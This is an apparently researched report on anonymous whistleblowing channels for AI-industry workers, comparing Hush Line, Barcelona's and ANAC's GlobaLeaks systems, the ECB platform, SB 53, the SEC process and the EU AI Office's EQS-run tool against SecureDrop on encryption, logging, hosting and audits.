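Hush Line offers journalists and lawyers a tip line without having to run their own server, and sources can use it without an account or an app (*Open Source Whistleblower Software Without Self-Hosting*). In August 2026, its *Whistleblower Support Directory* listed 642 journalists and 125 attorneys, along with 24 SecureDrop and 12 GlobaLeaks sites. Its verified accounts include a Reuters reporter who covers cybercrime and a lawyer at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that represents whistleblowers.

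Hush Line's protection depends partly on the recipient. Science & Design's *Hush Line Threat Model* explains that if a recipient hasn't added a public PGP key, anyone with the database and its encryption key can read the messages. Before typing anything sensitive, a source should check the notice on the form that shows whether Hush Line will encrypt her message for the recipient.

She also needs to leave JavaScript on to get end-to-end encryption. As with the new SecureDrop Protocol, anyone who controls the server could then change the code that encrypts her message.

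Hush Line recommends Tor Browser but also works in an ordinary browser. It removes network addresses from its access logs and doesn't store timestamps, but it can't stop an employer from logging the visit. The address of its directory begins with "tips", which Pyrgiotis and Weber advise newsrooms to avoid.

Science & Design says it will resist requests to identify sources but must comply with legitimate legal demands. It could hand over a recipient's username, email settings and public key. It would have much less information about the source, unless she had bought something from its shop or made a donation and someone could link that transaction to her submission.

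A recipient's instructions can undo some of this. The Register, a technology news site, suggests in its Hush Line profile that sources upload evidence to a storage service such as file.io and send the link. It also asks them for an email address or Signal account. If the engineer did both in an ordinary browser, the storage company would receive her network address and possibly a readable copy of the report, and The Register would have a way to identify her. SecureDrop is the better choice for sending a document.

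### Psst and the lawyers

Psst is for someone who has seen part of a problem and suspects that colleagues have seen the rest. According to AIWI, it matches similar reports so that people can come forward together while staying anonymous. Hush Line's website quotes TIME as reporting that Psst's safe was based on Hush Line.

To match two reports, someone at Psst presumably has to read them, unless Psst uses a specialised method for comparing encrypted text. Encryption might hide a report from the company hosting the server, but not from Psst. In return, the engineer might learn that colleagues have reported similar results. If three have, a journalist can leave out details that only she knew and still have enough evidence for a story.

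Psst also offers consultations under attorney-client privilege, which Third Opinion can't. The privilege generally protects what a client tells a lawyer from disclosure in court. AIWI's guide also lists Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and The Signals Network, which offers legal help, safe housing and money. A lawyer who takes on the engineer's case will normally need to know who she is, so her identity would be confidential, but she wouldn't be anonymous. That may be worthwhile if she expects to lose her job.

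### Do AI workers know about these channels?

No published percentages show how many AI workers know about or trust their company's internal whistleblowing system. For *AI Companies*, a campaign that began in 2025, AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier AI companies and ran an anonymous survey. It reports that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's internal system, and that some thought a report would be useless or even a trap. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically found out if someone took training on the internal process.

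AIWI gives no sample size or percentages with these results, so they could reflect the views of a few unhappy people or of hundreds. They also concern companies' own reporting systems, not SecureDrop or Third Opinion. The closest evidence on outside channels is AIWI's statement that insiders often tell it they can go only to a journalist or a lawyer.

AIWI has developed a newer survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up, and AIWI plans to publish a report. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in the invitation, but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. These statements can't both be strictly true, which might matter to someone deciding whether to trust AIWI with a safety concern.

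*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. In the cases Beri and Baker (2026) studied, whistleblowers suffered retaliation 57–67% of the time and damaged their career prospects 43–57% of the time.

### Has an AI safety disclosure come through one of these systems?

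None of the published cases documents a disclosure made through an anonymous submission system. AIWI selected 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. Most reached the public through the press, in outlets including Reuters, the Financial Times, the Washington Post and The Information. AIWI's summaries describe people "familiar with" a matter, anonymous engineers and former employees, but don't mention SecureDrop, GlobaLeaks or Hush Line.

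"Anonymous" in these cases usually means that the newspaper didn't print the source's name, though the reporter may well have known it. A few of the 16 don't fit the label well, since one relied partly on named nonprofit leaders and another on senior Pentagon officials. Other AI workers have gone public under their own names, such as Jacob Coxon, who gave up his equity to leave Anthropic (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*).

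The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has used these systems, because SecureDrop advises journalists not to reveal how a leak arrived. Third Opinion would leave even less evidence, because its experts may not reveal that a question came through it, and someone who gets a reassuring answer may never make a disclosure.

Still, many of the 16 stories probably started in other ways. Business Insider spoke to more than 30 current and former xAI workers, and the Financial Times to eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing. Reporters with that many sources have usually approached some of them directly, and those sources didn't need a system for making first contact.

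Some sources may also turn to these systems too late to stay anonymous. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that they usually raise a concern internally, often more than once, before they approach the press. If the engineer has already objected to the evaluation results in two meetings, her employer has a short list of suspects however carefully she uses Tor.

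The employer can also try to identify the engineer after publication. According to AIWI's summary of a February 2026 report by The Information, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it looked for employees who had access to the leaked information. The report came from a single anonymous source. SecureDrop can't protect her from this kind of search, but a journalist can make it harder by leaving out exact wording and details that only a few people knew.

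## Intake systems of regulators outside the EU AI Office

A newspaper can publish an engineer's evaluation report, but a regulator may be able to order the company to produce the underlying tests. Public authorities usually accept reports through an ordinary web form, though Barcelona's city hall and Italy's national anti-corruption authority, ANAC, tried submission systems closer to those newsrooms use.

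### Barcelona's ethics mailbox

In January 2017, Barcelona opened the Bústia Ètica (ethics mailbox) for reports of misconduct in the city's administration and among its contractors. The city and Xnet, a digital rights group, built it on GlobaLeaks. Xnet (2017) called it the first public anti-corruption box to use technology like Tor and GlobaLeaks.

A source can open Barcelona's ethics mailbox in any browser, or in Tor Browser if she wants to hide her network address. The launch presentation, Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Bústia Ètica i de Bon Govern* (2017), gives an ordinary web address and no onion address. A Tor user's traffic would therefore leave Tor at the last relay, and the city would see that relay's address instead of the source's.

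The city runs the software on its own private cloud, in a section cut off from the office network. Only the unit that investigates reports has the private key for reading them. One administrator appoints the recipients but can't open cases, and another makes backups but can't read them. The city also has a written procedure for recovering documents in an emergency, so there must be some way to read them without the investigators' copy of the key. The presentation doesn't identify who has that access. It also mentions a test by ethical hackers but gives no results.

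The unit listed its changes to GlobaLeaks in a later talk, Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Bústia Ètica i de Bon Govern* (2022). It had spread the system over three layers of servers instead of one, added a security auditor who checks how staff use it, added a way to send signed official documents to an anonymous source, and stopped recipients from deleting cases. The talk describes the connection as encrypted "end to end" by HTTPS, but HTTPS protects a report only until it reaches the server.

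In Barcelona, the city runs the intake system and is often the source's employer too, which creates a problem that an outside regulator wouldn't have. The city had 14,221 staff in 2022. If one of them files a report through Tor from her desk, the city's network carries her connection to Tor and the city's cloud receives the traffic at the other end. Someone with access to both sets of logs could compare the times. The unit that reads the reports is independent and has a duty of secrecy, but the people who run the network may not be part of it.

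### Who used the mailbox?

Ayuntamiento de Barcelona's *Memoria 2020/2021/2022* (2023) gives the number of reports the unit received by any route, and how many came without a name:

| Year | Reports | Anonymous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 499 | 204 | 41% |
| 2018 | 299 | 136 | 45% |
| 2019 | 357 | 185 | 52% |
| 2020 | 386 | 127 | 33% |
| 2021 | 376 | 141 | 38% |
| 2022 | 362 | 136 | 38% |

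About 97% of these reports came through the mailbox. The unit received only 63 reports in 2016, before the mailbox opened, and it treats the jump to 499 as evidence that the tool worked. That comparison somewhat overstates the mailbox's effect, since the city created the unit in 2016 and the launch brought publicity. But reports never fell below 299 a year afterwards, and the unit says that anti-fraud offices in Catalonia and Valencia also received more reports after copying the design.

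A report counts as anonymous here if the source left out her name, whether she used Tor Browser at a library or Chrome at work. Chrome was the main browser among visitors to the mailbox's information site, so Tor users were probably a small minority.

The city knows about Chrome use because it ran Google Analytics on that site, so Google received data about people reading how to report corruption. A landing page that uses Google Analytics would not qualify for SecureDrop's directory. In 2022 the site had 8,159 visits and the mailbox received 354 reports, or one for every 23 visits, so a visit alone is weak evidence that someone reported, though it would be much stronger if that person were the only visitor from a small office.

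### What went wrong in Barcelona

By 2020, GlobaLeaks had become slow at searching old reports, and the fix was to upgrade it. Because the city had adapted the software, the upgrade took many meetings, more than 300 test cases and a check that about a thousand real cases were intact after the move. The unit describes no problems caused by Tor.

Those thousand cases also show how much an operator can accumulate. The server would have held about 92 cases at 2020's rate under GlobaLeaks' default deletion period.

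The unit's worst problems arose after reports left GlobaLeaks, because it managed cases in an adapted SAP accounting system that couldn't keep them confidential. Staff had to encrypt each file before saving it and decrypt it each time they read it. In 2020 they moved to a purpose-built system. The city's technicians weren't allowed to see the contents, so one of the unit's two lawyers and its only administrative assistant spent about four months labelling 47,000 documents by hand. Corrections continued until the end of 2022.

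In early 2023, the city's data protection office examined the mailbox, found that it complied with data protection law and called it good security practice. This legal review is useful, but it was internal to the city and did not include a software audit.

### ANAC's onion service

Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, launched its national whistleblowing platform with onion services. The Tor Project's *Italian Anti-Corruption Authority (ANAC) Adopts Onion Services* describes the platform as a customised version of GlobaLeaks. It attributes the decision partly to a 2017 Italian law that required IT systems for whistleblowing, and partly to an international anti-bribery standard that calls for anonymous reporting. The Tor Project expected the software to reach all of Italy's roughly 20,000 public agencies.

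In February 2018, ANAC told people who had reported by phone, email or official post to resubmit their reports using only the platform (*Comunicato del Presidente del 6 febbraio 2018*). This was good advice for later messages, but it couldn't erase the records left by the original reports.

ANAC's *Whistleblowing* (2019) counts 364 reports in 2017, 783 in 2018 and 439 in the first half of 2019. ANAC sent 20 reports to prosecutors in 2018 and 33 in the next six months, and took this increase as a sign of better reports and growing trust. The new law and the platform arrived at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much either contributed to these changes. The announcement does not give the share of reports that were anonymous or sent through Tor.

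The way ANAC bought the software caused a long dispute. ANAC's president, Raffaele Cantone, gave its side in a letter to Fabio Pietrosanti, who had first proposed GlobaLeaks and by then led the Hermes Center. Hermes had helped ANAC build a prototype for free in 2015. ANAC then held a public tender to maintain it, and LA.SER ROMAE won the contract. A firm connected to Pietrosanti had also bid, although Hermes had agreed to stay out. Hermes then publicly questioned how ANAC was building the platform, and ANAC replied in the letter that it had its own guidelines and automatic tools for checking the quality and security of its suppliers' code.

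In January 2019, ANAC published code for other public bodies to reuse (Cantone, 2019, *Comunicato del Presidente del 15 gennaio 2019*). Hermes took ANAC to court. According to *The first AGPL compliance case settled in an Italian Court*, a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, ANAC had changed the licence and the credits and hadn't fully met its obligation to provide the source code. ANAC's *Whistleblowing* (2020) reports that the two sides settled in September 2020.

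The missing code matters to sources as well as lawyers. Outsiders can audit GlobaLeaks because all of its code is public. But if an authority changes the software and publishes only part of its version, a source can learn much less about the system she is using from an audit of GlobaLeaks.

### Does ANAC still use Tor?

ANAC's onion service may no longer exist. In guidelines written after a 2023 change in the law, ANAC said it was preparing a web platform that sources would open through a link on its website. The instructions for reaching the form don't mention Tor. ANAC amended its guidelines on external reports in November 2025, according to WhistleblowingIT's *New ANAC Guidelines on internal whistleblowing channels published*, so a source would need to check ANAC's current page for an onion address.

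The platform in the guidelines relies mainly on confidentiality. It hides the source's name from investigators until a custodian approves a request to see it, which GlobaLeaks can also do. The head of the investigators' office has to make the request, and the custodian doesn't learn the name. ANAC will give the name to a prosecutor who asks for it.

A source can still stay anonymous and answer questions with a random code of 16 letters and digits. If the code uses 26 letters and ten digits, there are

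36¹⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ possibilities,

about 800 million times as many as for GlobaLeaks' 16-digit receipt. The extra length is sensible because the code works until five years after ANAC closes the case. But when ANAC has too many reports, anonymous ones go to the bottom of the list. An engineer who wants quick action therefore has a reason to give her name.

People can also report by phone. The operator types in the report and attaches a recording of the call, so phoning would be a bad choice for anyone whose voice the employer might recognise.

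### The European Central Bank's platform

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large banks and takes reports about breaches of banking law. It doesn't regulate AI developers, but its privacy statement shows how much one major EU institution discloses about its reporting platform.

A source can report to the ECB without giving a name and exchange messages with it through a platform that an outside company runs on cloud storage. The ECB says that personal data on the platform are encrypted and that the company can't read them, but it doesn't say whether the encryption is end-to-end or server-side.

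ECB staff copy the report into the bank's own records system and then delete the personal data from the platform. A break-in at the outside company would therefore expose less, but the long-term risk moves to the ECB's internal system. If the report concerns banking supervision, the ECB keeps the data for 15 years after closing the case. If a source accepts the form's confidentiality waiver, the ECB can pass her details to a national authority that gives a good reason for wanting them.

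The ECB may use large language models in its supervisory work, and may use the European Commission's AI services to translate or summarise text. An AI regulator that did the same would need to choose its models carefully. If it pasted an engineer's report into a commercial chatbot made by her employer, it could disclose the report to the company she was reporting.

The next table compares the three platforms. "Not stated" means that the authority's description of its platform leaves the point out.

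| | Barcelona | ANAC | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a source connects | Website, with Tor Browser as an option | Onion service in 2018, website in the 2023 guidelines | Website |
| Where encryption happens | On the city's server, if it works like standard GlobaLeaks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who hosts it | The city | Not stated | An unnamed company |
| What it logs | Administrators' actions; not stated for sources' addresses | "Users'" actions, which may or may not include sources | Not stated |
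| Can staff question an anonymous source? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audits | Hacking test and data protection review, described only briefly | Not stated | Not stated |

All three authorities say people can report anonymously. None says whether it records the source's network address, which the engineer would want to know before using an ordinary browser.

### National authorities under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives national authorities a role, but the EU AI Office oversees general-purpose models, so an engineer at a frontier developer would normally report there. National channels matter more for people who work with other AI systems, such as a tool for screening job applicants.

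Some national bodies refer people to the European Commission. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvia's central bank, describes two tools run by the Commission and lists no channel of the bank's own. The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to an AI company. The complaints tool is open to anyone but requires a name. The tools' web addresses differ by a single word, so people could easily pick the wrong one.

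The Latvian page also uses Google's bot-detection service, reCAPTCHA. Someone reading about anonymous reporting there in an ordinary browser would probably reveal their IP address to Google before reaching the Commission's tool. Barcelona made the same kind of mistake with Google Analytics.

The EU's whistleblowing directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, according to the Ayuntamiento de Barcelona. Spain chose to accept them.

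### California's two agencies

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious AI risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the state Attorney General. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way to report "critical safety incidents". Reporting these incidents is mandatory for developers and optional for members of the public. A report must include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

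SB 53 doesn't require either agency to encrypt reports on the source's device, accept connections through Tor or provide a way to ask anonymous reporters questions. It also leaves hosting, logging and audits to the agencies. It is stricter with companies, since a large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on its investigation. Under SB 53, the engineer therefore has a right to anonymous follow-up from her employer but not from the Attorney General.

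The law also protects employees by exempting their reports from California's public records act, so their employer can't get a copy simply by requesting one. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary with combined, anonymised information, which is much safer than revealing when each report came in.

### An anonymous tip through a lawyer

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes tips through an online portal or on paper. It enforces securities law, so it might be interested if an AI company had misled investors about its safety tests. The SEC pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties, but anonymous tipsters need a lawyer to qualify.

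Under the SEC's Rule 21F-9, the engineer fills in the form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer. The lawyer checks her identity and submits the information without her name. She has to agree in advance that the lawyer will hand over the signed form if the SEC suspects she knowingly lied and asks for it. She has to identify herself to the SEC before it pays her.

Filing through a lawyer solves some of the problems that Tor and a codename solve. If the lawyer files online, the portal receives the lawyer's network address. The SEC can send questions to the lawyer, so the engineer can't lose contact by forgetting a code. But her lawyer holds a signed document that proves who she is, which makes her a confidential source rather than an anonymous one. She also faces the first-contact problem again, because she has to find the lawyer without leaving a trail.

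A whistleblower who doesn't want a reward can send the SEC a tip without hiring a lawyer or giving a name. The SEC's rule doesn't cover how the portal should treat the sender's network address, so using Tor Browser in a public place would be safer.

### Do regulators have good reasons to avoid Tor?

Regulators can reasonably worry that many people will find Tor too difficult. The agreement between ANAC and Hermes mentioned Italy's accessibility rules, which public websites have to meet. Barcelona's experience suggests that regulators should respond to these concerns by making Tor optional. People there who had never heard of Tor could use the ordinary website, and 59% of sources between 2017 and 2022 gave their names. The main danger is that someone who needs Tor will use the ordinary website without realising what it reveals, so regulators should explain the difference before she starts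 filling in the form.

Case management is a more serious objection. Cantone wrote that ANAC's platform had to work with the authority's existing systems, and Barcelona's experience shows how difficult that can be. But staff there had to encrypt and label files by hand because the contents were secret, whether or not a report had arrived through Tor. An ordinary web form would have required the same work if the city had protected the reports equally well.

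Records rules can require a regulator to keep reports for years, which conflicts with GlobaLeaks' short deletion period. The regulator can still accept reports over Tor, because it can keep the report and the messages without collecting the source's address. WhistleblowingIT, a GlobaLeaks service for Italian organisations, doesn't log network addresses or browser details and lets sources use Tor Browser, according to its *Documentazione a supporto del titolare per la valutazione di impatto* (2024). Tor becomes more useful if a regulator's lawyers insist on logging every connection, because the log will contain a relay's address instead of the source's.

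Officials may also fear receiving many useless reports. Barcelona rejected 96 of the 1,124 it received from 2020 to 2022 and partly rejected another 50. In 2022, it judged that 163 of 362 reports could go to the city's ordinary system for complaints and requests. Sorting them takes a lot of work, but the figures don't show whether anonymous reports were less useful than named ones. Investigators can also use the mailbox to ask an anonymous source for evidence.

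Xnet argues that no corruption mailbox can promise anonymity without tools like Tor and GlobaLeaks. It distinguishes an "anonymous" mailbox from an "anonymized" one, which collects identifying data and promises to delete them later. This seems like the right rule for what authorities should promise. A regulator with only an ordinary web form can offer confidentiality, which will be enough for many complaints, but it shouldn't promise anonymity to an engineer who is hiding from a technically skilled employer.

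Quite small organisations can set up this technology. Xnet's *Whistleblowers* reports that more than 300 institutions have installed Xnet's GlobaLeaks mailbox. A regulator that keeps its current form can let Tor users reach it, as long as its filtering service doesn't block Tor's publicly listed relays. An onion service takes more work, but it keeps the whole connection inside Tor.

Barcelona had more trouble finding people to handle the reports. Its unit, which had two lawyers, started 2020 with 551 unfinished cases and received about 375 new ones a year. By the end of 2022, it had cut the backlog to 329 but described its staff as exhausted. An AI regulator would also need someone who could read an evaluation report and judge whether the results were as bad as the engineer reporting them feared.

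## The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool compared with SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), it was the first channel any regulator had set up for AI professionals. The office ought to have people who can judge an evaluation report.

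The European Commission accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or other AI systems that the AI Office oversees. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the tool's FAQ, which lists former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members as eligible. AIWI says people outside the EU can also use the tool, so an engineer in California could report through it.

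Her evaluation report probably falls within the tool's scope, because the AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and deal with the risks they find. The AI Office also invites reports on "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". She doesn't need definite proof that the company broke the law.

Sources can use the AI Office's tool to write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can then return to a "secure inbox" to read and answer questions without giving their names. Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need a source's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

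*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives the AI Office's deadlines for responding to a report. If the engineer sends hers on Tuesday 1 December 2026, the Office should confirm receipt within seven working days, by 10 December. Within 14 working days, by 21 December, it should tell her whether it can handle the case. By 1 March 2027, or 1 June in exceptional circumstances, it should tell her what it has done. AIWI gives the first deadline as seven days, which would be 8 December.

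A source can use these dates to limit how often she connects. The engineer could plan to check the inbox three times instead of every week, but she might then leave an investigator's question unanswered for more than two months.

### Two channels that require a name

The European Commission also runs two complaints channels, and neither is anonymous. Anyone can use the AI Act Complaint Tool, which covers AI systems that only the AI Office supervises, such as those built into the largest online platforms. The Commission doesn't accept complaints there about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of general-purpose model makers. An engineer who mistakenly used the tool to report a breach of those duties would give her name to a channel that couldn't take her complaint.

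The third channel is for companies that build products on somebody else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells them to sign a form and email it. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the accused company can see the file to defend itself. A start-up that complains about its model supplier should therefore expect the supplier to learn that it complained.

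The privacy statement PPC Land describes covers only that third channel. But a case that began with an anonymous report could raise the same problem, because the company's lawyers will want to see the evidence. Even if the AI Office kept the engineer's name secret, it could expose her by showing the company a draft that only six people had.

### Did legal protection begin in August 2026?

Protection against retaliation for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin on 2 August 2026, and it probably did. PPC Land reports that the Act became generally applicable that day. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in July, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. PPC Land doesn't mention a delay to whistleblower protection, but it doesn't confirm that the protection began either, so an engineer should check with a lawyer before relying on it.

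Before that date, the FAQ warned sources that they had "no legal protection against retaliation by your employer" if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act. EU law already covered some reports, for example on product safety or privacy. AIWI argued that the EU's whistleblowing directive already applied to the AI Act because the Act is a product safety law, but a source who relied on that argument would have been taking a big risk.

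Anonymity mattered more in the months before August because it was often the only protection a source had. A source who was identified and dismissed might have had no claim against the company. Since August, an engineer in the EU should at least be able to challenge a dismissal.

The change does much less for staff in the United States. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that they can use the tool, but the AI Office can't protect them from retaliation. AIWI says that some might qualify for protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders, but they would have to follow the SEC's own procedure. For most American engineers, the main safeguard is still the AI Office's confidentiality.

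### The company behind the tool

The whistleblower and complaints tools both have addresses ending in integrityline.app, according to Latvijas Banka. Integrity Line is a commercial product from EQS Group, a Munich compliance software company with around 600 staff. PPC Land found EQS's copyright notice at the foot of the complaints tool. The Commission's own page about the whistleblower tool doesn't name the supplier.

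The address is also a problem because it begins with "ai-act-whistleblower". HTTPS doesn't hide that name, so if the engineer opens the tool in an ordinary browser, her employer's network log or her home internet provider's records could show the word "whistleblower" next to the time of her visit. Pyrgiotis and Weber warn newsrooms against "tips" addresses, and this one is more explicit. The Commission could have put the form on a page of its main website instead.

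Thoma Bravo, an American investment firm, took over EQS in early 2024 and held about 98% of its shares. EQS Group's *Submission of a squeeze-out request by Pineapple German Bidco GmbH* (2024) announced that a holding company controlled by Thoma Bravo's funds had asked to buy out the remaining shareholders. A source who fears the US authorities has good reason to ask whether an American court could get access to data in Europe, although American ownership doesn't automatically allow this.

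EQS's other customers appear to include OpenAI and Meta, which have an interest in AI regulation. The website where EQS published its *Security Advisory* lists both companies but doesn't show which products they use. There is no sign that one customer can see another's reports. But ISGroup found flaws in how GlobaLeaks separates organisations that share a server, so the Commission should be able to explain how EQS keeps its customers' reports separate.

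The European Central Bank (ECB) uses, or has used, the same supplier. Its *Record of processing activity* (2020) names EQS as the outside company that processes reports made to the ECB about banks.

### What EQS promises

EQS makes the following claims about Integrity Line on its product pages. They are the vendor's own, and they describe the product in general rather than the AI Office's copy of it:

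- The software encrypts every report with a 2048-bit RSA key, and HTTPS protects the connection.
- EQS stores no network addresses, location data or device details.
- The customer holds the decryption keys, and EQS "can at no time access" the reports.
- EQS and its data centres have ISO 27001 certificates.
- Outside testers try to break into the product every year.

The University of Luxembourg's *Whistleblowing privacy notice* (2023) also states that EQS stores encrypted data and can't read it. The university is another EQS customer and may be repeating its contract, so the notice adds little evidence for EQS's claim.

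Cryptographers usually rate an RSA key 2048 bits long as about as hard to break as guessing a 112-bit random number, which is far beyond today's computers. A large quantum computer could break it, but it could also break the keys that SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks use now. An attacker would look for an easier way in, such as a server that handles the report before it is encrypted.

### Which machine encrypts the report?

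EQS Group doesn't clearly explain whether the engineer's browser encrypts her answers before sending them. One product page suggests that it does, because it describes the report's content as travelling in encrypted form under a public and private key, in addition to HTTPS. The company's security page, *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline*, also uses the term "end-to-end", but GlobaLeaks and AIWI have used that term for systems in which the server receives readable text.

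The same security page mentions a web application firewall, which checks what visitors send for signs of an attack, such as database commands typed into a form. If the engineer's browser encrypted her answers before sending them, the firewall would receive ciphertext it couldn't read, and could check very little of what she wrote. EQS may accept that limit, or her answers may reach its servers in readable form.

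The Commission's description doesn't establish whether the tool's server handles readable reports. Creatives Unite reports that the tool has "certified encryption mechanisms", but an ISO 27001 certificate doesn't certify a particular encryption design. In *Securing the Digital Space*, the Commission promises encryption "in transit and at rest" for a similar tool under the EU's law on online platforms. SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks offer that too, but their servers still handle readable reports between those two stages.

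The Commission could easily show whether the form encrypts submissions in the browser by giving researchers a test copy and letting them watch what the browser sends. Even if the browser encrypts everything, whoever controls the server could still change the encryption code, as with Hush Line.

It is also unclear what "keys in the customer's hands" means in practice. In GlobaLeaks, a recipient's password unlocks her key. EQS offers customers single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their usual work account instead of a separate password. If the AI Office's three recipients log in that way, the software must store or unlock their keys by some other method. That method would determine whether someone who took over a recipient's work account could also read the reports.

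### Who else might handle a report

EQS uses outside companies to host its software. SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026), a report on EQS's compliance with a data protection code, says customers can choose between Amazon's cloud in the EU and private clouds in Germany, France and Switzerland. The Commission's page doesn't state which option the Commission chose.

EQS also sells AI features that sort reports, score how serious they are and translate them, according to EQS Group's *Give your people a safe way to speak up*. A language model needs readable text to do this. If a customer chooses AI services, Microsoft or Amazon may process the data, according to EQS Group's *List of Subcontractors*.

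Both of those companies make AI models. If a Microsoft engineer reported her employer and the AI Office had turned on Microsoft's translation, the company could process a report about itself. Microsoft would presumably have to keep customers' data separate from its own business, but few sources would be comfortable with this.

The AI Office may have avoided using an outside translation service, since the Commission has AI translation services of its own. Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) mentions translation mechanisms in the tool but doesn't name a supplier. The Office ought to tell sources which service it uses, because they can write in any of the 24 official EU languages and the three recipients are unlikely to read them all.

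EQS makes daily backups and stores them for several years in different data centres. If the AI Office deleted the engineer's report in 2027, an encrypted copy could survive until the end of the decade, unless the Commission's contract sets a shorter period.

### What happens to her network address?

EQS makes only a limited promise about network addresses. In one version, the company says it stores no addresses "on these servers", meaning the machines that host Integrity Line. The hosting company may keep its own logs. The web application firewall also blocks further communication from suspicious visitors, and firewalls normally recognise visitors by network address. EQS might keep those addresses for a few minutes or for months.

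The engineer can avoid the problem by using Tor Browser. The Commission's page contains no onion address or advice about Tor. The tool is an ordinary website, so Tor Browser should open it unless the firewall blocks Tor's relays.

Other public bodies with ordinary web forms advise sources on which devices and browsers to use. MIRRI, a Slovak government ministry, tells sources in its *Odporucania pre zvysenie bezpecnosti* to avoid work computers and to consider Tor Browser for very sensitive material. The AI Office could add two similar sentences to its page without changing any software.

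### Certificates and private test results

EQS doesn't publish its code, so outsiders can't check the company's claims against it. EQS supports those claims mostly with certificates and with tests that it shows to customers.

SCOPE Europe's approval depends partly on EQS's ISO 27001 certificate. SCOPE Europe asked EQS for samples and extra details on selected topics, including subcontractors and data deletion. For IT security, it relied mainly on the certificate and did no further in-depth checks. Counting the certificate and the approval as two separate security reviews would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

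EQS also reports a data protection audit by the accounting firm PwC under ISAE 3000, a standard for checks on matters other than financial accounts. The audit had a different purpose from the security tests in which testers searched SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks for exploitable bugs.

Integrity Line has two versions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for EQS Integrity Line (legacy)* (2021) says the older version will get no new security assessments, and EQS last assessed it in May 2021. The newer version is part of the Compliance COCKPIT platform, which the Alliance's *Listings for EQS Group GmbH* has included since August 2025. The AI Office launched its tool three months later, so it probably uses the newer version, though neither EQS nor the Commission's page confirms this.

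In October 2026, EQS told customers about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws could have let a stranger run code on an affected server without logging in. EQS said it had patched or otherwise protected all its systems by 21 October and had seen no sign of an attempted attack. It offered further details only to registered customers.

That seems a reasonable response, and SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks have had serious flaws too. But a source can look up a SecureDrop flaw in a public database and read how it worked. EQS itself says that many flaws in hosted software never get an entry in such a database, so she can learn very little from a search that finds none for Integrity Line.

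### The three systems side by side

In the table, "not disclosed" means that neither the Commission's page about the tool nor EQS's product pages give the information for the AI Office's copy. The tool has its own FAQ and confidentiality policy, which a source should read before sending anything.

| | SecureDrop | GlobaLeaks over Tor | AI Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network anonymity | Yes, because sources must use Tor | Yes | None built in; EQS says it stores no addresses |
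| Readable text on the server | When a report arrives | When a report arrives and when a recipient opens it | Not disclosed |
| Who holds the keys | The newsroom, away from the server | The server stores them, locked with recipients' passwords; escrow gives administrators access too | The customer, according to EQS; details not disclosed |
| Hosting | The newspaper's own building | The operator decides | Not disclosed |
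| Open source | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published security audits | Several | Several | Not disclosed |
| Follow-up | Seven-word codename | 16-digit receipt | Secure inbox |
| File metadata | Stays in the file | Stays in the file by default | Not disclosed |

The AI Office's tool handles follow-up well, though the strength of the inbox login matters. GARDP, a medical research organisation that uses Integrity Line, describes a password-protected inbox for each source. If the AI Office's tool lets the engineer choose her own password, she should pick a long, random one that she doesn't use anywhere else.

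### One report from a home connection

Suppose the engineer sends an 8 MB evaluation report from home at 9:50 p.m. A month later, an attacker obtains the host's network logs and a copy of the database with the stored files. The attacker has no decryption keys and never controlled the server while it was running.

If a source used a newspaper's SecureDrop one evening, someone with the server's logs and database could see that the server exchanged data with the Tor network that evening, but not the source's address. They could also see the time of the source's latest message and the size of an encrypted file, but they couldn't open the file because the key is in the newsroom. To connect the submission to the source, they would also need records from the source's end, such as the internet provider's, and would have to match the timing.

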